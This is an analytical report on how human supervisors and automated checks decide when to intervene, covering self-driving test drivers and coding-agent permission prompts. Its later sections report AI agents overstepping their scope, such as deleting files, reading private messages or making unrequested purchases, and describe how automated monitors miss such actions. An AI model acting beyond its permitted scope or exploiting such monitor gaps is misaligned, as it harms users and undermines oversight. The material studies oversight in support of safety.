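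*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", a formal version of this stepwise approach for self-driving cars by Bishop and others. A formula shows why the steps should be small. If every fault rate was equally plausible beforehand, then after r clean actions, the probability that the next n will all be clean is (r + 1) / (r + n + 1). After 3,000 clean actions, this gives a 91% chance that the next 300 will all be clean, but only a 50% chance for the next 3,000.

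The table applies the same idea to the supervisor's threshold in the 10,000-action example. It uses the upper bound to decide when to loosen the threshold, so the organisation needs a reasonable initial estimate for the first stage. It also assumes that a missed fault remains 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Assumed fault rate | Threshold | Actions needed with no faults | With one fault | With two faults | Return to the stage above after |
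|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.34 | Starting stage | – | – | – |
| 0.3% | 1.95 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 2,100 | 6 faults in 1,000 actions |
| 0.1% | 2.50 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 | 3 faults in 1,000 actions |

The organisation should count actions and faults from when the current version begins work, including the faults that supervisors caught. It should not restart the count after each fault and wait for a clean run, because a system with a fault rate of 0.3% will produce a run of 1,000 clean actions by chance after about 6,400 actions on average.

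The requirements for loosening and tightening differ so that the threshold doesn't keep moving back and forth. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) shows why this can happen. Its landing controllers' observed success rate rose quickly during training, but statistical confidence that they were ready rose more slowly and fluctuated near the level required for approval.

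At a fault rate of 0.1%, one fault is expected in every 1,000 actions, so a single fault doesn't disprove that rate. Three or more would occur by chance in about 8% of 1,000-action periods. If the true rate had returned to 1%, the third fault would come after about 300 actions on average, and using the looser threshold until then would cause only about 40 units of extra harm.

Some events should tighten the threshold without waiting for a count:

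- **A fault that caused, or could have caused, much more harm than the calculation assumed.** The supervisor should go back to the starting stage until someone has found the cause and recalculated the threshold.
- **A new version of the system.** The count starts again, unless the developer can show that the change could not affect the faults in question.
- **New conditions or more important work.** The old record counts for only part of its length, and a larger harm from missed faults lowers the threshold even if the fault rate is unchanged.
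- **A change in supervision.** If supervisors get more systems to watch or a second task, they may catch fewer faults, and harm that they used to prevent will start to appear.

The last of these requires a record of the safeguards as well as the system. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) does this for a mechanism that switches off machine-learned perception when necessary. It uses each success or failure in operation to update the probability that the mechanism will work, and recalculates the risk of the whole system. An organisation can do the same with its supervisors by recording how many planted faults they catch at each stage. If they catch fewer than the threshold implies, they may have stopped looking, and the organisation should reduce their other work before loosening the threshold further.

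## Test drivers and robotaxi monitors

Self-driving cars provide some of the best evidence of what supervisors do on real roads. The car records what its sensors detect, so when a test driver takes over, engineers can study the situation the driver faced. The industry calls any switch out of automated mode a disengagement. It is a handover if the software detects a failure and prompts the driver to take control, and a takeover if the driver decides to step in. The number of takeovers therefore depends on the driver's threshold for intervening. The recording doesn't show what would have happened without the takeover, so engineers have to simulate it.

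### How counterfactual replay works

Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how Waymo does this:

1. Engineers give the driving software the car's position, speed and acceleration at the moment of the takeover, along with the recorded sensor data. The software then drives a simulated car for the next few seconds. For the published results, Waymo used the software version that was on the car that day, because later versions had benefited from the same incidents.
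2. They check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of another road user. If it doesn't, they conclude that there would have been no contact.
3. If it does, they replace the other road user's recorded movements with those of a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid a collision.
4. If the two still touch, they estimate the severity from what the car hit, the speed and the angle.

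The third step is the weak point, because nobody knows exactly how other people would have reacted. Schwall and colleagues describe a car that slows for a pedestrian near a crossing. The test driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the car behind doesn't need to brake. In the first simulation, the software slows the car and the one behind hits it, although a real driver would probably have braked.

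A fraction of a second in response time can determine whether the model predicts a collision. Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph), 15 metres apart, and the front car brakes at 4 m/s². If the rear driver responds after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², the rear car stops about 2 metres short of the front car. If the driver responds after 2 seconds, the cars collide at a relative speed of 6 m/s. People's response times vary by more than half a second, but Waymo's published results assume a single response to each situation. Schwall and colleagues suggest that future replays could give probabilities instead.

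Some replays also depend on a judgement about how a particular person would have behaved. In one, the software stopped the simulated Waymo car at night, and a car coming the wrong way then hit it at 29 mph. The engineers assumed that the other driver would not have swerved, because the driving suggested severe impairment or tiredness.

The method can also miss a contact, because Waymo uses the model of human reactions only when the first simulation shows an overlap. Suppose a test driver takes over and sounds the horn, and a car that was about to pull out stays where it is. In the simulation, the software drives past the stationary car without contact. Without the horn, the other car might have pulled out, so the replay could count a justified takeover as a false alarm. Early takeovers are the hardest to judge, because the simulation has to run longer before the danger has passed.

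### Google's takeovers as its software improved

Google's first report to the California Department of Motor Vehicles covered September 2014 to November 2015. The company had told its test drivers to take over if they had any doubt about safety. After reviewing the takeovers, it reported that 69 were necessary for safe operation. From replays, it predicted a contact in 13 of them. According to *Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016), the other 56 also raised safety concerns, including how well the software perceived traffic lights, gave way to pedestrians and cyclists, and obeyed traffic laws.

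The monthly figures show how the takeovers changed as the software improved.

| | September 2014 to April 2015 | May to November 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles in automated mode | 144,500 | 279,800 |
| Safety takeovers | 32 | 37 |
| Takeovers with a predicted contact | 11 | 2 |
| Takeovers per 100,000 miles | 22 | 13 |
| Predicted contacts per 100,000 miles | 7.6 | 0.7 |
| Takeovers without a predicted contact, per 100,000 miles | 14.5 | 12.5 |

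Predicted contacts per mile fell about tenfold, but takeovers fell by only 40%, and takeovers without a predicted contact hardly fell. This would happen if the software improved and the drivers kept the same threshold for taking over. They would have fewer real faults to catch, but normal driving would alarm them as often as before.

Under the expected-cost rule, the drivers should have raised their threshold for taking over as faults became rarer, unless the harm from a missed fault had grown. But Google had good reasons to keep it low. About 5% of the later takeovers still prevented a contact, others revealed mistakes such as failing to give way, and engineers could use every takeover to improve the software.

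With only 11 and 2 predicted contacts, the true improvement could be anywhere from about twofold to nearly a hundredfold. Choosing where to split the months after seeing the data can also exaggerate the contrast. Google decided which takeovers to report, so a change in its reviewers' standards could look like a change in the drivers' behaviour.

Waymo's *Disengagement Report* (2016) lists 0.13 safety takeovers by test drivers per 1,000 miles, which Waymo presented as a 19% reduction from 0.16 in 2015. But the rate had already been 0.13 from May to November 2015, so it had stopped falling. Meanwhile, handovers caused by technical failures fell from 0.64 to 0.07 per 1,000 miles. Waymo did not report how many of the 2016 takeovers would otherwise have ended in contact, so we can't tell whether the drivers were still catching as many faults or were raising more false alarms.

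### What Waymo's drivers prevented in 2019

Waymo later published replay results for 6.1 million miles that its cars drove with test drivers around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019. In 27 cases, a takeover prevented a contact that the replay predicted would otherwise have happened. In two others, a collision followed the takeover, but the replay predicted a worse one without it. Schwall and colleagues therefore count 29 predicted contacts.

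In 2019, more than 99.9% of disengagements would not have ended in contact, which implies at least 29,000 disengagements, or one every 210 miles. Contact was predicted in 19% of the 69 takeovers Google reported for 2014–15. Google counted only takeovers it considered necessary for safety, while the 2019 figure includes every time a car left automated mode, so the difference doesn't show that test drivers had become far more cautious. Many of the 2019 disengagements had nothing to do with a suspected fault, so the 99.9% were not all false alarms.

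By a rough estimate from the 2019 data, test drivers prevented 27 of the about 46 contacts their cars would otherwise have had, or 59%. The other 19 contacts occurred, but in at least 13 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, which a test driver can do little to prevent. Excluding those 13, the drivers prevented 27 of 33, or 82%.

Four of the prevented contacts followed the same pattern. The Waymo car was slowing to turn right, with its indicator on, when another car tried to pass it on the right. Each time, the test driver took over. In the simulations, the software made the turn and the cars collided. Similar takeovers like these are especially useful to engineers because they point to a situation the software handles badly rather than to one nervous driver.

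Other companies may not get the same results from their supervisors. Waymo chose people with good driving records, trained them in defensive driving, had strict rules about phones and continually monitored them for drowsiness. Schwall and colleagues also warn against treating the supervisors' performance as typical of human drivers, since the supervisors could give their full attention to watching for trouble.

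None of the actual or predicted contacts was likely to cause severe injuries. But by the 3/n rule, 6.1 million miles without a severe collision rule out only rates above about one per 2 million miles. Dixit and colleagues cite a rate of one death per 108 million miles on California's roads, so even this much test driving provides little evidence about the most serious faults.

### Do drivers react more slowly as miles accumulate?

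Dixit and colleagues also examined whether test drivers respond more slowly as they grow used to the system. They measured the time from the alert until the driver took control in handovers that Google and Mercedes-Benz reported in 2014–15. The average was about 0.83 seconds at both companies, based on 165 handovers at Google and 487 at Mercedes-Benz. That is much faster than the 2.72-second average in simulator studies, probably because test drivers are trained and expect failures.

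Reaction times increased slightly with the total miles each company had driven. The correlations were 0.16 for Google and 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz, both statistically significant. Dixit and colleagues attribute the increase to growing trust.

There are several reasons to doubt this. Even the higher correlation explains less than 3% of the variation in reaction times. The miles are the company's total, so someone who started supervising in the last month counts as having the most experience. Nobody measured the drivers' trust, and the software and the types of failure may have changed over the same period. Reaction times were also counted from the alert, so the data can't show whether drivers became slower to notice faults that triggered no alert, which is where complacency would do the most harm.

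Any effect on responses to alerts was probably small. Waymo's average response time in 2016 was 0.90 seconds, 0.07 seconds longer than Google's earlier average. At 20 m/s (45 mph), a car travels 1.4 metres in the extra 0.07 seconds.

Dixit and colleagues also found that takeovers were more frequent in months with more handovers per mile (correlation 0.73). They infer that drivers who experience failures trust the car less and take over more readily. That is plausible, but a poor software version or a month on difficult roads would increase both. Combining data from two companies with very different disengagement rates can also produce a strong correlation, even if neither company's data shows one.

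### The fatal crash in Tempe

Google's drivers stepped in when they had any doubt. In Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, the supervisor of an Uber test car wasn't watching the road when the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across it. The crash happened about 19 minutes after the supervisor began driving the car, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Highway Accident Report*.

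The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, Bus & Motorcoach News reported. It repeatedly changed its classification of her and recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. The investigators found that Uber had programmed the software to hold back hard braking for one second in an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. During that second, the car relied on the operator.

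The car was travelling at about 40 mph. A driver who responds within a second and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop from that speed in about 45 metres, which the car would otherwise cover in 2.5 seconds. An attentive operator could therefore have started to respond about three seconds after the software first detected Herzberg and still stopped in time, if Herzberg was visible by then.

Video from inside the car showed the operator looking down for a long period towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video. A lower threshold for intervening would not have helped, because she wasn't looking at the road. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

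Less than five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each test car from two to one. Fortune notes that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two. If each operator looks away 10% of the time, independently of the other, both are looking away only 1% of the time. The benefit would be smaller if each relied on the other to watch, but a second operator can also tell the first to put a phone away. Uber's test unit also had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

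Uber told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Like Waymo's replays, this prediction comes from the company's own simulation, but it uses newer software. It suggests Uber fixed this fault, but it doesn't show how the new version would handle a pedestrian it had never encountered.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. In 2020, prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The threat of prosecution may persuade some supervisors to put their phones away, but it does little to make it easier to watch a system that almost always works. Companies can do more by monitoring attention, shortening shifts and adding a second operator.

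### Tesla removes its monitors

Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin began with about a dozen cars, each with a monitor on board, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). By August 2026, the fleet appeared to be driving without monitors, according to Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026). In early September, Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. The next day, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, said it was in contact with Tesla and evaluating the launch, according to Stanciuc's *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout* (2026).

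Nobody inside a car without a steering wheel can take over the driving. A passenger or remote employee may still be able to stop the car, but stopping can't prevent every collision. For example, a car about to be hit from the side may need to keep moving.

Tesla's crash record is weak evidence of whether the monitors were still necessary. Its crash reports, including four that Walford described in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* (2026), leave out the crashes that monitors prevented. As with remote driving, successful interventions are missing from the record, so nobody outside Tesla can calculate how often the cars would have crashed by themselves.

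Based on Waymo's 2019 data, its cars would have had about 46 contacts without test drivers instead of 19, or 2.4 times as many. If Tesla's monitors prevented the same share of contacts, removing them would multiply contacts by 2.4 unless the software had improved in the meantime. The true factor may be lower, since a monitor in the passenger seat can do less than a test driver at the wheel.

In November 2026, Motorhead reported that robotaxi crashes had increased faster than miles driven. We would expect this if the monitors had been preventing crashes, but harder routes could have the same effect, and small crash counts can vary a lot by chance. Motorhead also found a rise in serious crashes among customers who supervise Tesla's driving software themselves. Part of that rise may be due to city driving, which had grown from 36% to 42% of their miles.

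Tesla could separate these explanations by removing the monitors on some routes first, keeping them on similar ones, and comparing the crash rates. It could also publish the replay results for the monitors' last few months. Almost no predicted crashes over enough miles would be much better evidence for removing the monitors than the number of crashes with monitors on board.

### Why disengagement counts can't rank companies

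For years, California published the number of disengagements each company reported, but a low number was not reliable evidence of good software. For 2014–15, Dixit and colleagues calculated about 1 disengagement per 1,000 miles for Google and 980 for Mercedes-Benz. Tesla would have ranked first because it reported none, although it provided no further data.

In 2016, nine companies reported 2,578 disengagements, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo reported 124 of these and drove more than 95% of the miles. The other eight therefore averaged at least 73 disengagements per 1,000 miles, more than 350 times Waymo's rate. Waymo's better software must explain some of this gap. But the companies also tested on different roads, were at different stages of development and gave their drivers different instructions.

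The drivers' threshold alone can greatly change how many interventions a company reports. Suppose two companies have identical software, but one's drivers step in at a 2% probability of a fault and the other's wait until a fault is more likely than not. In the 10,000-action example, the first company would report 64 times as many interventions, even though its testing was much safer. Publishing a ranking would also give companies a reason to tell their drivers to wait longer.

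The definition of a disengagement also varied. The 2016 rule covered detected failures and cases where safe operation required the driver to take over. Waymo's cars left automated mode many thousands of times that year, but the company considered only 124 of these reportable. A company that interpreted "requires" more broadly would have reported more disengagements and looked worse.

Disengagement counts still have some use. *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed* cites research by Favarò and colleagues that treats disengagements as critical indicators for improving the technology. A company can learn from the trend in its own counts if its routes, instructions and definitions stay the same. Even then, takeovers can fall much more slowly than the faults they are meant to catch, as Google's figures from 2015 show.

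California has stopped collecting disengagement counts. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation of automated mode, including precautionary and routine ones. Waymo applied the requirement much more narrowly in 2016. Under the new rules, a company must report a takeover only if the test driver was responding to a system failure.

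California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announced new rules on 28 April 2026. The rules require companies to report hard braking, immobilised vehicles, miles travelled and a wider range of collisions. Some provisions took effect immediately, and the DMV is phasing in the rest. According to the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the department can also restrict a company's testing after an incident, for example by requiring test drivers in the cars under certain conditions.

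The change removes one reason for drivers to hold back, because a precautionary takeover no longer makes the company look bad. But companies still have to interpret the rules. The *Order to Adopt* defines a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. It isn't clear whether this includes software that works as designed but misjudges another driver, as Google's did with the bus in 2016. If it doesn't, and the test driver brakes gently in time, the mistake may never appear in the data.

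A fairer measure would add actual contacts to those that replay predicts, as Waymo did for 2019. A contact would then count whether it happened or the driver prevented it, so in principle the driver's threshold for intervening would not affect the total. In practice, the total depends on how the replay models other people's reactions, and Waymo's models are proprietary. To compare companies this way, a regulator would have to either require them all to use the same model or run the replays itself.

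## Approving and interrupting AI agents

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software by reading files, editing them and running commands. Its supervisor is usually the developer who gave it the task, and who would prefer to spend the time on other work. Most of the agent's actions are harmless, but a single command can delete a database or publish a company's private code.

There are two main ways to supervise an AI agent. In the first, the agent shows a permission prompt, a request for approval, before each action. The supervisor can prevent harm by refusing, but a long task may bring hundreds of prompts. In the second, the agent works by itself and the supervisor interrupts when something looks wrong. This takes far fewer decisions, but the supervisor has to notice the problem, and an interruption can't bring back a deleted file. Interrupting therefore works better for faults that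 develop over many steps, such as a misunderstood task, than for single irreversible commands.

Users don't always know whether their role is to approve an agent's actions or to interrupt them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), an analysis of five commercial agents, found that Anthropic's Claude sometimes let a model approve an action without telling the user, even under the "Needs approval" setting.

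### How experienced users supervise

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary.

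That may be right, but the shift to automatic approval probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Suppose users interrupt at one fixed rate when they approve each action and at another when approval is automatic. For the average to rise from 5% to 9% while automatic approval goes from 20% to 40% of sessions, the two rates would have to be about 1% and 21%, and a gap that large seems unlikely.

Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. It adds that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some of the shift may come from people changing a setting they never wanted. The heaviest users may also have trusted the agent more from the start. The figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of the February report had averaged about five a day. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*,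 Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that the autonomy they gave their agents varied more between developers than between activities.

Many interruptions are unrelated to a fault. In Anthropic's data, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 19%, the user had received enough help, wanted to take the next step personally or had changed the requirements.

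*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check, using almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers agreed to share. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. The rate was stable over time and similar whether the agent wrote all of the final code or none of it, so there is no sign that people interrupt more when they delegate more. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures, because the analysis didn't follow individual users as they gained experience.

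The same developers pushed back after about 46% of prompts, once the agent had finished its turn. Most of their supervision therefore happened afterwards. That works well for code, which they can correct before anyone uses it, but it is too late for a command that has already deleted something.

Neither study counted the faults that users missed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, which could be good judgement or inattention. To test whether interrupting works better than approving, a company would have to assign similar users at random to one method or the other and compare how much harm each group failed to prevent.

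### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve permission prompts by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't show this. In the 10,000-action example with a fault rate of 0.1%, a supervisor with the best threshold steps in on less than 1% of actions, so refusing 3% isn't obviously too little. A user may also reject a safe plan because it isn't what they wanted, which happens less often with a command to run tests.

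In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 developers how they handle permission prompts. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, which is consistent with the expected-cost rule.

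Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't always check its actions as carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

Sometimes reading the approval prompt closely wouldn't help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent had automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files.

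### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic also tested directly whether people stop dangerous commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work with a coding agent in a test environment. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, its automated check. The company's totals imply the following breakdown.

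| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. Requiring approval from both the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone, so supervisors this inattentive would add almost nothing.

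The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This resembles the decline in detection over a long watch, but part of the drop may have another cause. Testers who approve everything immediately reach the fiftieth prompt sooner than those who read each one, so the later figure could include more of the careless testers.

The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a dangerous command and little reason to refuse one. Anthropic didn't report how often the testers or the check stopped harmless commands in the same sessions. Without those false-alarm rates, readers can't tell whether the testers and the check differed in sensitivity or only in their threshold for stopping a command.

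Anthropic sells the product that won. The programmer Simon Willison finds it plausible that constant prompts make people careless, but he asked for more independent confirmation. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he also noted that the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

People can do much better than 13.6%. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The agent took 18 actions, of which 7 went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve or refuse every action blocked 60% of the actions that went beyond the task and allowed 94% of those it required. They had three advantages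 that a developer deep in a long session lacks: there were only 18 prompts to read, all were in plain language, and more than a third concerned an action that they should have refused.

### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions with manual approval and in auto mode, all from May and June 2026 and flagged for review by its safety systems. A model graded how much harm each session had caused and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

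These sessions avoid the artificial setting, but nobody assigned users to a mode at random. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer interviews published by Anthropic, describes an engineer who uses auto mode for ordinary work but checks each action by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more of the work that could cause serious harm. The difference between the two modes would then partly reflect users' sensible choices about when to use each one.

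The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose six in every 10,000 sessions caused serious harm in each mode, and the systems flagged all six. If they flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions per 10,000 in total, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though the modes were equally safe. Publishing the number of harmful sessions per 10,000 in each mode would remove this uncertainty, but it would not account for the difference in work between modes.

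### Automated approval in two stages

Auto mode became the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design.

Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. Edits inside the project also skip the check because the user can review and undo them. A model checks all other actions in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, the second stage reasons about the same information before making the final decision. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

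Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions: 10,000 from its employees' work, 52 real "overeager" actions (in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted), and 1,000 simulated data leaks.

| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed | Simulated leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first stage has a low threshold, and the second has a higher one. Because Anthropic had only 52 overeager actions, the true miss rate for both stages could be from about 9% to 30%.

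Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on the fault rate and on how much worse a missed fault is than a false alarm. If 1% of actions are faults, the second stage avoids about 800 false alarms and misses about 10 more faults in every 10,000 actions. It avoids about 77 false alarms for each extra missed fault, so it is worthwhile if a missed fault is less than 77 times as bad as a false alarm. At a fault rate of 0.1%, the limit is about 780 times.

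The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens after an action is blocked. When Claude Code blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry. If the agent had to stop and wait for its user, one false alarm late in the evening could waste a whole night.

Less harmful false alarms justify a lower threshold. Suppose a missed fault is 50 times as bad as interrupting the user, but a false alarm only causes a retry, which is a tenth as bad as an interruption. A missed fault is then 500 times as bad as a false alarm, and at a fault rate of 1% the first stage alone would be the better choice.

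Claude Code limits these retries by returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, partly to guard against an agent that keeps pushing towards a harmful result. False alarms would use up the 20 blocks after about 235 checked actions on average with the first stage alone, compared with about 5,000 with both stages. Without the second stage, long sessions would therefore soon return to the frequent prompts that made the testers careless.

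Anthropic says the check is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

### Telling the check what the user allows

This problem is much worse when the user's request is vague. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the automated checks in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. The tasks included cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and many requests didn't make clear whose jobs or files the user meant. The checks approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope.

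In 132 of the 143 such actions, the agent broke a rule that was in neither the request nor anything it had read. The researchers then resubmitted the same actions, first with the original request and then with an added statement of the limits, such as deleting only a named person's files.

| | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, limits stated |
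|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, although the fall in wrongly blocked actions for Codex was not quite statistically significant. Changing the threshold could not have reduced both. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no actions outside those limits in 384 runs.

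Using a stronger model helped less. Misses in Claude Code fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but only because the new model refused to give a verdict in the second stage, and the product treats a refusal as a block. In another set of tasks, wrongly blocked actions rose from 23 to 134 out of 224. In effect, the threshold for blocking had dropped so low that the check blocked most actions that reached the second stage.

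These miss rates are much higher than Anthropic's 17% partly because the benchmark includes deliberately vague requests. But users do write vague requests, and writing one sentence about what the agent may access or change takes less effort than answering dozens of approval prompts.

### Cursor's figures

Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* describes a similar check in the coding tool Cursor. The check is stricter when a mistake would do more harm, as the expected-cost rule recommends. Like Claude Code, it explains each block to the agent, which can then try something safer. Unlike Claude Code's check, it can open project files before deciding, which gives it more evidence about what a command will do.

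Cursor's check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. Some business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked.

Cursor's 4% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.4% because it includes justified blocks, while Anthropic's figure counts only harmless actions. If 1% of the actions Cursor's check reviewed were faults and it caught them all, three quarters of its blocks would be false alarms. If 4% were faults, there might be no false alarms. Cursor didn't publish a miss rate either, so the figures show that the check seldom bothers users but not how much it protects them.

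Gomes and McPeak also ran the same cases repeatedly. When the check allowed a case six times and blocked it four times, they usually found that the check's instructions were unclear and tightened them. Organisations could test human supervisors in the same way, since a threshold that changes between identical cases adds both false alarms and missed faults.

### Supporting supervisors or asking them less

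Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that supervising agents gradually makes people worse at it. An agent produces more text and takes more actions than its user can follow. The user approves without fully understanding, gets less practice at the underlying work, and becomes less able to recognise faults. If developers then train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to write confident, simplified plans that tired people accept.

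They want developers and employers to treat the needs of supervisors as seriously as the abilities of agents. Their proposals include:

- asking supervisors to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation;
- planting known errors in the agent's work, and giving supervisors who miss them a break, a different task or more training;
- having people regularly do the work without AI;
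- giving oversight to someone who doesn't benefit when the agent's work goes through.

The paper argues for these measures but doesn't test them, and some of its evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. The measures also take time. Recording an independent view makes sense before a change to a payment system, but few developers would do it for each of 200 prompts. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring supervisors can turn into workplace surveillance and that people may dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less.

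One proposal is for people to make fewer but more important decisions. Anthropic argues that requiring approval for every action creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. They want to save human attention for decisions that need judgement and let people review related actions together, but they think supervisors need breaks, training and the right incentives as well as better prompts and tools.

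Yan's experiment suggests that showing people fewer prompts does not help them block more of the actions that go beyond the task. One group saw all 18 prompts and blocked 60% of the 7 such actions. For a second group, a model approved 8 harmless actions itself, leaving 10 prompts that included all 7. This group blocked 54%. A third group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent did ask, they blocked 33% of the actions that went beyond the task.

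Overall, the third group blocked only 40% of these actions, although its members saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18. Perhaps having written rules already made people feel protected. Yan assigned some of the group's participants after random assignment had ended, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The experiment also can't show the effect of a much larger cut, such as from hundreds of prompts to a handful.

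A more promising approach is to ask people only about things they know that aren't available to the check. A user knows whose files they meant, whether a plan fits their purpose, and whether they want a message to go out in their name. Two of the engineers Vorwerck interviewed keep messages to other people under their own control for this reason. People should also be asked about irreversible actions, and there may be few of them. In Anthropic's February data on agents that other companies had built with its models, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. With so few prompts, each one can describe in plain language what the action will change, and an employer can plant a few errors among them to test whether people are still reading them.

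## Checking whether the threshold is right

To check a threshold, an organisation needs to know what share of faults its supervisors catch and what share of harmless actions they stop. Its ordinary records seldom contain either figure.

### What the log leaves out

Supervisors log their interventions, but a missed fault enters the records only if someone notices the harm and traces it back to the fault. A count of interventions can therefore look reassuring while being weak evidence that the threshold is right. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocks something in about 10% of coding sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, and calls this "evidence it's doing real work". But auto mode wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless actions, so if a typical session has 26 checked actions, false alarms alone would produce a block in about 10% of sessions.

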